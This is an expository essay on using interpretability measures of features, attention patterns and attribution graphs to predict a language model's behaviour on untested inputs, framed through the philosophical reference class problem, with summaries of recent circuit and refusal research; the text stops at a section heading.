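# Predicting a model's behaviour on an untested input when its internal matches with tested inputs conflict

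## What is a reference class, and how can a model's internals supply one?

Nobody can test a large language model on everything people will ask of it, so evaluators test it on hundreds or thousands of inputs and use the results to predict how it will behave on the rest. Often they rely on surface resemblance. If the model answered forty questions about medicines well, they argue, it will probably answer the next one well too. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model between input and output, offers a different kind of resemblance. If the model processes a new input in the same way as a group of tested inputs, an evaluator may argue that it will behave on the new input as it did on the group.

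"In the same way" can mean several things, though. Researchers can compare two inputs by the concepts that seem to be active in the model (its features), the earlier words it draws on (its attention pattern), or the chain of steps that leads to its output (its attribution graph). A new input may share its active features with one group of tested inputs and its attention pattern with another, and the model may have behaved well on one group and badly on the other. Predicting the model's behaviour on the new input is then a version of the reference class problem, an old question in probability theory.

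### From a group to one of its members

Insurers reason from a group to its members when they set a premium, and doctors do the same when they give a prognosis. Paul Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* uses the example of a neighbour's dog called Flint. Five per cent of dogs have fleas and Flint is a dog, so the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Philosophers call this step a direct inference, and they call the group, in this case dogs, the reference class. More generally, if a share *u* of the class *R* has the property *T*, and *c* belongs to *R*, then there is reason to believe that *c* has *T* with probability *u*. The reason is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it even if both premises remain true.

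When someone tests a model, *c* is an untested input, *T* is acceptable behaviour, and *R* is a set of inputs that share some description with *c*. The share *u* is the pass rate, the proportion of tested inputs in the class on which the model behaved acceptably. Unlike Flint, who is one of the dogs, an untested input can't be one of the tested inputs, so the evaluator has to assume that the tested members of the class are a fair sample of everything that fits the description, including the untested input. If the testers picked easy cases, the pass rate is too high even if the class is well chosen.

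Choosing the class is harder. Flint is also a small dog, a dachshund and a brown dog, and fleas may be more common in some of those groups than in others. The English logician John Venn illustrated this problem in the nineteenth century with an imaginary man called John Smith. Suppose 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups, and nothing about him settles which figure to use.

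Venn thought the problem was mild when one class lies wholly inside another, as dachshunds lie inside dogs. The narrower class's statistics then fit the individual more closely, and the only reason not to use the narrowest class is that it contains too few cases. He thought the problem was much worse when the classes overlap and neither contains the other. For example, he supposed that a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten consumptives. Both statistics are true of the classes a consumptive Englishman belongs to, but consumptive Englishmen might still nearly all die there or nearly all recover. Predicting the effect on him requires records of people who are both English and consumptive, which Venn's imagined adviser doesn't have. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but as Thorn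 points out, this doesn't help when the classes merely overlap.

A rodeo example, which L. Jonathan Cohen devised in 1977 and Renée Bolinger sharpened in 2020, illustrates the same point. Of the 1,000 people at the rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of them paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if he is classed as a member of the crowd, 0.10 if he is classed as a scout, and 0.33 if he is classed as a Canadian.

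We can deduce from the raw counts that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which adds up to eleven, but only ten people paid in total. So someone who is both a scout and a Canadian must have paid, and Alfred is the only person who is both. Someone who knows only the three rates can't make this deduction.

### Features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the model updates through a stack of layers. A typical layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text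 and repeats the process.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) worked around this by training a second network to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute. The second network has up to 30 million units for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a penalty during training keeps the number active at any one token to around a hundred. Many of these units, which researchers call features, respond to something a person can recognise.

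Some features are easy to name. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give the example of one that fires whenever Texas comes up. Others are harder to name, such as a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that seemed to respond to the word "is" on one prompt. When Birardi and Paulo tried further prompts, it fired on various short words just before "capital", and they concluded that its function is to promote "capital" as the next word.

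Jaccard similarity compares two inputs by their active features. It is the number of features active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one, and it runs from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical sets). Two requests with 300 active features each, 200 of them in common, score 200/400, or 0.5. The score depends on whether one pools features over the whole request or compares only those active at the last token, and on whether one counts faint activations.

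### Attention patterns

At every token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. The weights for all heads and tokens make up the input's attention pattern.

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three tokens of one request, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the corresponding tokens of another. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare such lists, multiplies the weights pair by pair, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The similarity here is 0.99. If the second list had been 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with the head reading mostly from the last token, the similarity would have been 0.26. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for a different purpose, to find neurons that play similar roles.

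To compare whole inputs, an evaluator would average the similarity over all the heads, or over those that seem to matter for the behaviour. If the inputs differ in length, the evaluator also needs a rule for which tokens correspond. For example, the evaluator could compare how much the last token attends to the system's instructions, the user's question and an attached document, ignoring exact positions.

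### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how the model got from a particular input to a particular next token. Researchers often use the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". Arora and colleagues recount that earlier analyses found similar circuitry in several models, which first retrieves the state that contains Dallas and then that state's capital. In the graph, features for "Dallas" lead to features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote "Austin".

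The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the output, and some error terms. The weight of an edge between two features is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. A feature active at 3 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues designed the method so that the edges into a feature add up to that feature's total input. To make this work, they hold the attention pattern fixed at its values for that input. The graph therefore shows what information passed from one token to another, but not why an attention head read from that token.

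It's also an estimate. The learned features never reproduce the MLP blocks perfectly, so error terms make up the difference and the outputs match exactly on the input in question. The real model may still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by strengthening or weakening features, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs.

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. The default settings in *Circuit Tracing* cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt still had 1,182 features after pruning. Arora and colleagues, who trace ordinary neurons instead of learned features, keep a neuron only if it accounts for more than 0.5% of the output score.

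Two graphs match to the extent that they share nodes or, more strictly, edges, and Jaccard similarity can measure either. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the pull that a number mentioned earlier exerts on a later estimate, by comparing the circuits for low and high anchors. A circuit is the part of a model that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour over a whole set of inputs. With 5% of the edges kept, roughly two thirds of each circuit also belonged to the other. If the two circuits are the same size, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.5, a lower figure for the same overlap.

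### How alike is alike enough?

To get a reference class from any of these measures, someone has to pick a threshold. Two inputs that score above it match and belong in the same class. A higher threshold gives a smaller class whose members are more alike.

The same similarity threshold can also produce different classes depending on the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, with whole components as the units and under one method of attribution, the circuits for any two tasks had a Jaccard similarity between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for a grammatical task (working out who receives something in a sentence) were identical. With single neurons as the units, no pair in any model scored above 0.19, apart from two tasks taken from the same benchmark of science questions. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore put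 all six tasks into one class when the units are components, but would separate nearly all of them when the units are neurons. These are circuits for tasks, and single inputs may behave differently, but an evaluator who compares single inputs also has to choose the units.

Even the way ties are broken can change how similar two circuits look. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that many attention heads had exactly the same score, and that choosing among them by a fixed rule made circuits look much more alike than choosing at random, which lowered the overlap to about 0.03. The paper also reports overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 between circuits extracted repeatedly from a single version of a model, so a threshold of 0.9 on that measure would count those circuits as coming from different models.

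Attribution graphs also require choosing a target, which is the output or concept the graph leads to. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced graphs for truthfulness and for reasoning on the same prompts, and the average overlap of their features stayed below 0.07 whichever layers it compared. Any description of an input's attribution graph therefore needs to name the target. It is safer to choose the target, the units and the threshold before looking at any pass rates, because otherwise an evaluator can easily keep adjusting them until the class has the pass rate they hoped for.

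### Why predict what one could simply run?

An obvious objection is that reading a model's internals on an input already requires running the model on that input, so we could let it finish and see what it does instead of predicting it.

When the behaviour is one short answer that is always the same and easy for anybody to check, running the model is enough and prediction adds nothing. But a lot of the behaviour that evaluators care about comes well after the model first reads the input. A model that can use tools may take hundreds of steps, and it's better to know about a harmful one beforehand. The model's internals do carry information about later behaviour. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations, and found that they could predict several behaviours before the model had produced any output, including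 declining to answer and failing to follow a required format. Work that *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reviews similarly recovered the final answer partway through a long chain of reasoning, well before it appeared in the text.

Sampling is another reason. The model samples its tokens with some randomness, so one run shows only one outcome, but the evaluator wants to know how often the bad outcome would occur. If a model misbehaves on an input once in 50 runs, ten runs will all be clean about 82% of the time. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained probes to estimate these frequencies directly from the activations. The probes did much better than random guessing or always predicting the average in every setting tested. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* also distinguishes what happens in the current run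 from what would happen over many runs of the same input or related inputs.

Judging an output can also take much longer than producing it. A model can write a thousand lines of code in minutes, but an expert may need a day to find out whether the code has a security hole. And sometimes the evaluator wants to predict behaviour on a whole kind of input, such as requests in Welsh or contracts longer than fifty pages. The evaluator can then run a few examples, read the model's internals to see which tested inputs they match, and use the model's record on those inputs to predict how it will handle the rest.

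An attribution graph leads to a token whose score the model has already computed, so using the graph to predict that token would be circular. The same applies when Arora and colleagues trace their graphs from the five highest-scoring next tokens at once, because the model has computed those scores before the tracing starts. A graph can only help predict something beyond that token, such as what the model does twenty steps later or how an expert will judge the finished work.

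### One request in three classes

The choice of description can change the prediction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company tests an AI assistant that can read and change the files on a user's computer. The testers give it 1,000 requests and count a run as a pass if the assistant does the job and leaves alone every file that the request didn't cover. For each request, they also record the assistant's internals as it produces the first token of its reply, long before it touches any file. The assistant passes on 950 requests, so the base rate, meaning the pass rate over all tested requests, is 95%.

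A new request comes in. The testers run the assistant on it only as far as the first token and read the internals. Using thresholds they set beforehand, they find that the new request matches 200 tested requests in its active features (class F), 50 in its attention pattern (class A) and 5 in its attribution graph (class G).

| Class | What its members share with the new request | Tested | Passed | Pass rate |
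|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing in particular | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| F | Active features | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| A | Attention pattern | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| G (inside F) | Attribution graph | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| F and A together | Features and attention pattern | 0 | – | – |

In this example, every member of class G is also in class F by assumption. The assumption is natural because the nodes of an attribution graph are mostly active features. Class A contains only 5% of the tested requests but 30 of the 50 failures, and none of its tested members are in class F.

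The new request belongs to all three. Direct inference gives it a 0.95 chance of passing from the base rate, 0.98 from its features, 0.40 from its attention pattern and 1.00 from its attribution graph. Classes F and A have the troublesome kind of overlap Venn described, since both contain the new request and neither contains the other. The testers have no record for requests that belong to both.

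## How can features, attention patterns and attribution graphs match different tested inputs?

In the invented example, the new request matches one set of tested requests on its active features and another on its attention pattern. This can happen because each description covers only part of what the model does, and two inputs may be alike in one part but different in another.

Suppose the new request asks the assistant to rename a folder of invoices and comes with a forty-page attachment. The tested requests in class F are also about renaming and sorting files, so they activate many of the same features, but none has a long attachment. The tested requests in class A ask for many different tasks, but all have long attachments. When the assistant starts replying to them, its attention heads attend mostly to the attachment and hardly at all to the user's instructions. No tested request is in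 both classes because the testers never thought of combining a renaming job with a long attachment.

### What a list of active features leaves out

A feature can be active without affecting the output. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on an early word in two requests, and it can affect the end of each request only through one attention head. A list of active features would show the same value for it in both requests. But if the head gives that word a weight of 0.8 in the first request and 0.05 in the second, the feature contributes sixteen times as much in the first.

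Features with little effect can also dominate the similarity score. Ameisen and colleagues can prune most of a graph's nodes and keep most of the behaviour it explains, so most active features probably matter little for any one token. Two requests might each have 300 active features, 30 of which account for most of the effect on the output. If they share only the other 270, their Jaccard similarity is 270/330, or 0.82. Many evaluators would call that a match, even though the requests have no important feature in common.

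Features that respond to the same words can also push the output in opposite directions. Arora and colleagues often saw this among the neurons they traced. When they grouped neurons with ordinary clustering methods, between 10% and 23% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output they examined. They reduced this to 0.1% or less with a method that requires neurons in a group to be similar both in what they respond to and in how they affect the output.

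Comparing only the features at the last token also misses a lot. Arora and colleagues looked for the neuron in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that contributed most to the next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time.

### What an attention pattern leaves out

An attention head has one set of weights, the QK circuit, that determines where it reads, and another, the OV circuit, that determines what it copies from there (*attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a post on the forum LessWrong). An attention pattern records only where the head reads. If a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the fifth word of two requests, the patterns agree, even if that word is "invoices" in one and "passwords" in the other.

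Some heads also behave much the same way on almost any input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits of all six of its tasks, and three of them were attention heads. One of these heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself. A head like that will match on nearly any pair of inputs, so an evaluator who averages over all heads may find that all the inputs look alike.

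An attention pattern also doesn't show why the head read where it did. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers lack tools for finding out, and offers one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) offers another, called ACC++. For a head that reads from a particular token, ACC++ splits what earlier components wrote into separate signals and ranks them by how much they raise the attention weight. It then removes signals, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold, and treats the removed signals as the cause of the head's reading there. Repeating this backwards through the model gives a circuit for a single prompt.

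Franco and colleagues applied the method to a standard task called indirect object identification. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". They used 15 wordings and put the recipient's name first in half the prompts and second in the other half. Then they clustered the prompts by the Jaccard similarity of their circuits.

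In GPT-2 Small, the prompts fell into two clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the prompts fell into many smaller clusters that followed the wording. An evaluator who built a reference class from prompts with similar circuits would therefore get different prompts for the two models on the same task.

One head in GPT-2 Small attends to the recipient's name and copies it to the end of the sentence, whether that name comes first or second. But the signals that direct the head to the name differ so much between the two orders that their cosine similarity is negative. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a pair, and that mark makes the head attend to it. When the recipient comes first, the circuit relies on vaguer signs of parallel structure. Different signals can therefore produce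 matching attention patterns at this head on two prompts. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the difference between them, because a language model wrote the descriptions and only 63% of those for GPT-2 Small passed a statistical check.

Franco and colleagues found a similar split between languages when they ran the exercise in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in every language, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. When the researchers clustered prompts by their signals, the prompts separated first by the order of the names and then by language. An evaluator predicting behaviour in a new language from tests in English would find more matches by comparing components than by comparing signals.

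However, Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. Every cluster in the English exercise therefore has a 100% pass rate, so we can't learn from this study whether prompts with different circuits also have different pass rates.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph fills some of these gaps because it includes each feature's effect as well as its activation. But the standard method holds the attention pattern fixed, so the graph doesn't explain that pattern. Birardi and Paulo freeze attention when they compute their graphs. Arora and colleagues likewise stop their calculation from passing through the part of each attention head that determines which tokens it attends to.

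*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) begins to fill this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the explanation to the graph. Two inputs that match on the older kind of graph may differ on the newer kind, so an evaluator should say which kind was used. ACC++ has the opposite gap. It explains why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't trace what led an MLP block to produce a signal.

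The choice of target is a more serious problem for the file assistant. If the assistant begins most replies with "Sure", a graph traced from the first token explains why it wrote "Sure". Features that represent which files the user meant may have almost no effect on that word, so pruning would remove them from the graph, even though they could determine whether the assistant later deletes the wrong file. Those features would still be on the list of active features, and the attention pattern would still show heads attending to the attachment, but neither need appear in the graph. A perfect record in class G may therefore be better evidence about why the assistant starts politely than about whether it leaves other files alone.

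### When one class lies inside another

If graphs are unpruned and matches must be exact, classes of inputs based on graph matches are nested inside classes based on feature matches. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making attribution graphs, computes the direct effects of every feature whose activation isn't zero, so the feature nodes in an unpruned graph are exactly the input's active features. Two inputs with identical graphs must therefore have the same active features.

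Two inputs can have the same active features but different edges in their attribution graphs, because the edges between tokens depend on how much the attention heads carry from one token to another.

Two inputs can also have matching attribution graphs but different attention patterns, because an edge between features at different tokens sums the contributions from all the heads. Suppose two heads would each contribute 1 if they gave a token their full attention. If their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.2 on one input and 0.2 and 0.6 on the other, their total contribution is 0.8 both times, so the edge is the same.

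In practice, though, evaluators can't use exact matches. The full graph includes the input tokens as nodes, so a request exactly matches only itself. Even if evaluators ignore the tokens, two different requests will hardly ever activate hundreds of features to exactly the same degree. Evaluators therefore have to accept approximate matches, and with approximate matches the nesting can fail.

Pruning can make two requests' attribution graphs more similar than their active features are. Suppose two requests have 300 active features each and share 100 of them, for a Jaccard similarity of 100/500, or 0.20. Pruning leaves 30 features in each graph, 25 of them shared, so the pruned graphs have a similarity of 25/35, or 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the requests match on their graphs but not on their features.

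A feature missing from a pruned graph may still have been active on that input. Arora and colleagues drop neurons that account for less than 0.5% of the output score, and they note that a neuron can be kept on one input and dropped on another. A neuron that contributes 0.6% on one request and 0.4% on the next would appear only in the first graph, although its role has hardly changed.

Researchers also merge features into groups to make graphs readable, and two inputs can share a group without sharing the features in it. Birardi and Paulo's program sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". A human annotator put 21 features from the same prompt's graph into five groups.

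Both the program's and the human's groups contained features that affect the model's answer. When Birardi and Paulo weakened the features for another state and strengthened the grouped features for Texas, the model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of 49 states with the program's groups, 38 with the human's and none with random features.

The way an evaluator compares the groups can change which graphs match. A second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, might have groups for Oakland, California and Sacramento in place of Dallas, Texas and Austin. If the evaluator compares the groups by name, the two graphs share only "capital", "state" and "Say (capital)", which is 3 of 13 names, or 0.23. If the evaluator compares them by role (the city, its state, that state's capital), the graphs match perfectly, even though most of the features for the places may differ.

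Nesting can fail even without pruning or grouping if the evaluator measures one similarity over edges and the other over features. Suppose two graphs share a core of 50 features with 1,000 edges between them, and each graph also has 50 features of its own, each attached by one edge. The graphs then share 1,000 of 1,100 distinct edges, a similarity of 0.91, but only 50 of 150 distinct features, a similarity of 0.33.

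In the file assistant's case, all the tested members of class G are also in class F, but an untested request might still match on its graph and not on its features. The testers could rule this out by defining G to include only requests that also match on features.

### Do inputs from the same task have the same circuit?

Researchers have found that circuits vary a lot even within one task. Conflicting matches would be a minor problem if a model used the same mechanism for similar inputs and every reasonable method recovered it.

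*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. It then measured how much of each circuit consisted of units that recurred in at least half of the prompts. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the median share was 88.6% under one attribution method and 78.4% under another. When they were single neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively.

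The heads and blocks recur reliably partly because the model uses them across tasks. Switching off the heads and blocks in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off those in another task's circuit (5.4 points under the second method). For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points under the first method and 26.8 under the second.

In these results, whole components barely distinguish between tasks, while neurons overlap little even among prompts for the same task. A preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B found that learned features were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent within it. It would therefore not be surprising if only 5 of 1,000 tested requests matched the new one on a graph made of features.

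Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23 at the level of whole components, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the same job. They started with a circuit in GPT-2 that could identify indirect objects with the rest of the model's connections cut. Then they searched for a second circuit, with a penalty for each edge it reused from the first. Both circuits answered every test prompt correctly. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either.

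The researchers then ran the search twenty times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all twenty. Without the penalty, and with only the random starting point changed, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues also found that one standard method produced different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences, which shouldn't affect the task.

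Some researchers conclude that a task doesn't have a single circuit to discover. Low overlap between the circuits for two inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model handled them differently, since the overlap can be just as low when the inputs are the same.

There is some reason to doubt that the circuits are arbitrary. A circuit that can do a task when everything else is cut off may not be the one the intact model relies on. The agreement between runs also depended on what the search had to preserve. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the search only had to preserve the right answer, and 0.34 when it had to preserve the model's probabilities for every next token. Attribution graphs should also be steadier than these searches, because a fixed set of features and a fixed formula give the same graph each time. They still depend on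 which features the researchers trained and how they pruned the graph.

Counting shared edges can mislead. Chen and colleagues found three edges that formed a single path through GPT-2 and were enough on their own to answer 86.7% of the indirect-object prompts correctly. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. A similarity score based on thousands of edges would barely change in either case.

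### Do similar circuits do the same job?

Overlap is only a proxy for whether two sets of inputs rely on the same mechanism. If they do, a circuit found on one set should also work on the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this directly in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

The experiments covered four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads something like "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to recall what a given box contains. Each of 32 variants kept the task the same but changed its complexity, grammar or subject matter. For example, one variant had three people in the sentence instead of two. The three models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each was tested only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

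For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's edges. Then they measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 further prompts. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit preserves when researchers ablate everything outside it, which here means replacing its activity with activity from a prompt that has a different answer. If m is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one, then

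faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing).

For instance, if the gap is 4 with the full model, 0 with nothing and 1.08 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 1.08/4, or 0.27.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately. They measured how much the two circuits in each pair overlapped by the Jaccard similarity of their edges. They considered a circuit to transfer from one variant to another if it was about as faithful on the second variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

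| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs. Most of the failures were in entity binding, where 70 of 101 pairs transferred in only one direction. All nine pairs of sequence tasks transferred in both directions, so changing the surface of a task doesn't always change the mechanism.

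Overlap was a poor guide to which pairs would transfer. Pairs that transferred in one direction had slightly more overlap than those that transferred in both. Pairs that transferred in neither direction had less, but there were only seven, and 0.45 isn't far from 0.54. An evaluator who assumed that every pair with overlap above 0.5 shared a mechanism would often be wrong.

Overlap predicted transfer better when the variants formed an ordered series. In Qwen2.5, Rai and colleagues varied the position of the item the model had to recall. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps between 0.60 and 0.76, and overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. Transfer also weakened with distance. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

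Similarity scores also can't represent the one-way transfers, because the scores are symmetric. If input x matches input y, then y matches x to the same degree. But a circuit for adding three numbers might include everything needed to add two, while the circuit for adding two lacks something needed to add three. A good record on three-number sums would then be better evidence about two-number sums than the other way round.

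Rai and colleagues also showed that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. Yet when they extracted one circuit from a mix of both sets of prompts, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each task's own circuit. This circuit combined parts of the other two. So finding a circuit that works across a whole class of inputs doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

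To address this, they grouped the prompts before looking for circuits. For every prompt, they computed an attribution score for each edge in the model and kept the edges that accounted for 99% of the total. They then compressed each prompt's scores to 20 numbers and clustered the prompts with a standard algorithm. As a control, they divided the same prompts at random into the same number of groups.

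The sorting worked well when the differences were large. On a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts in GPT-2, it produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits found on each task's clusters worked on that task and failed on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits found on the random groups, which mixed the tasks, worked on both.

For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, 87% to 100% of the prompts fell into a cluster dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits from these clusters showed a clear division of labour in four pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, but random groups also showed some division in two of the seven. For the remaining 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The method seems to detect only big differences in mechanism.

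An evaluator would also need to decide which cluster a new input belongs to, which Rai and colleagues leave as an open question. The evaluator could choose the cluster whose average list of scores is closest to the new input's scores, but calculating those scores requires comparing the input with an altered version that has a different right answer. Such a version is easy to write for an addition sum but much harder for a request to tidy someone's files.

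Rai and colleagues' circuits also differ greatly from the classes in the running example, because they consist of attention heads and MLP blocks instead of features and describe sets of prompts instead of single ones. Faithfulness is also different from a pass rate. When a circuit fails to transfer, something outside it matters on the new prompts, but the full model may answer them just as well as the old ones. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a match on structure means a match in mechanism, but it doesn't measure how often inputs with different mechanisms have different pass rates.

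### Harmful requests that the model accepts

Research on refusals comes closer to a conflict between records. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, but the models sometimes do the opposite. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines which other requests these mishandled requests resemble inside the model.

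Zhao and colleagues studied two versions of Llama and one of Qwen2. The prompt template for these models adds a few formatting tokens after the user's request. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token, just before the reply. At each position and in each layer, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model had refused and another for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then used cosine similarity to test which average was closer to the activations for requests that the model had got wrong, meaning harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

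At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer, on average, to harmful requests it refused. At the end of the template, they were closer to harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. This held for all three models, though in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

An evaluator predicting whether the model will refuse a new harmful request could therefore get opposite answers. Suppose the activations at the end of the request group it with the refused harmful requests, while those at the end of the template group it with the accepted harmless requests. Direct inference from the first group gives a refusal probability of 1, because the model refused every request in it. Direct inference from the second group gives a probability of 0, because the model accepted every request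 in it.

The second answer is right for the accepted harmful requests in the study, but it comes late. By the end of the template the model is about to begin its reply, so the activations there may reflect a refusal or acceptance that is already largely settled. The evaluator gets a better prediction but has less time to act on it. The pattern is also an average, and some of the requests will not have followed it.

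Zhao and colleagues then showed that the two groupings reflect different things the model represents, and that both can affect its answers. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, measured at the end of the request. They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted requests, measured at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

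To separate the two effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the activations at the end of the request would better predict whether the model classifies a request as harmful, even though they are worse for predicting whether it will refuse.

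Matches can conflict even when they come from the same kind of measurement. Zhao and colleagues measured activations both times and changed only the token. An evaluator who had recorded activations at just one of those tokens would have found a single group of similar requests and had no reason to suspect another.

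## What does Reichenbach's narrowest-class rule decide, and where does it stop?

When matches conflict, an evaluator needs a way to choose between the records. Most philosophers start from Reichenbach's narrowest-class rule, which is to "take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". He stated it in *Probability and Induction*, the last chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, with the example of a forty-year-old man who has tuberculosis. To estimate the probability that the man will die, a doctor should use the death rate for forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, rather than the rate for all men of forty or for everyone with tuberculosis. Reichenbach added that a cautious doctor would also take an X-ray and use the death rate among patients in the condition it shows.

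The rule's two conditions, narrowness and reliable statistics, often conflict because a narrower class has fewer members to count. But Reichenbach let the doctor ignore any narrowing that leaves the rate unchanged. For example, the doctor can ignore the first letter of a patient's name, because nobody expects patients who share an initial to die at a different rate.

For Reichenbach, a probability describes a class, never a single event. A doctor who predicts that a patient will die is placing a bet, and the death rate in the patient's class determines how good the bet is. Two doctors with different records can therefore give the same patient different probabilities without either making a mistake. Similarly, the 98% is the pass rate of one class that the new request to the file assistant belongs to, rather than a fact about the request itself. The testers' records determine which classes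 they can use.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, divides this approach into two principles for cases where two direct inferences give inconsistent probabilities. In specificity defeat, one class is more specific than the other, and the inference from the more specific class defeats the other inference. In rebutting defeat, neither class is more specific, so the inferences defeat each other and we accept neither probability.

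In the running example, class G (matching attribution graphs) lies inside class F (matching features), so if we take the pass rates at face value, the rule uses G's 100% over F's 98%. Class A (matching attention patterns) overlaps with F, but neither lies inside the other, so the rule can't decide between F's 98% and A's 40%.

### Why prefer the narrower class?

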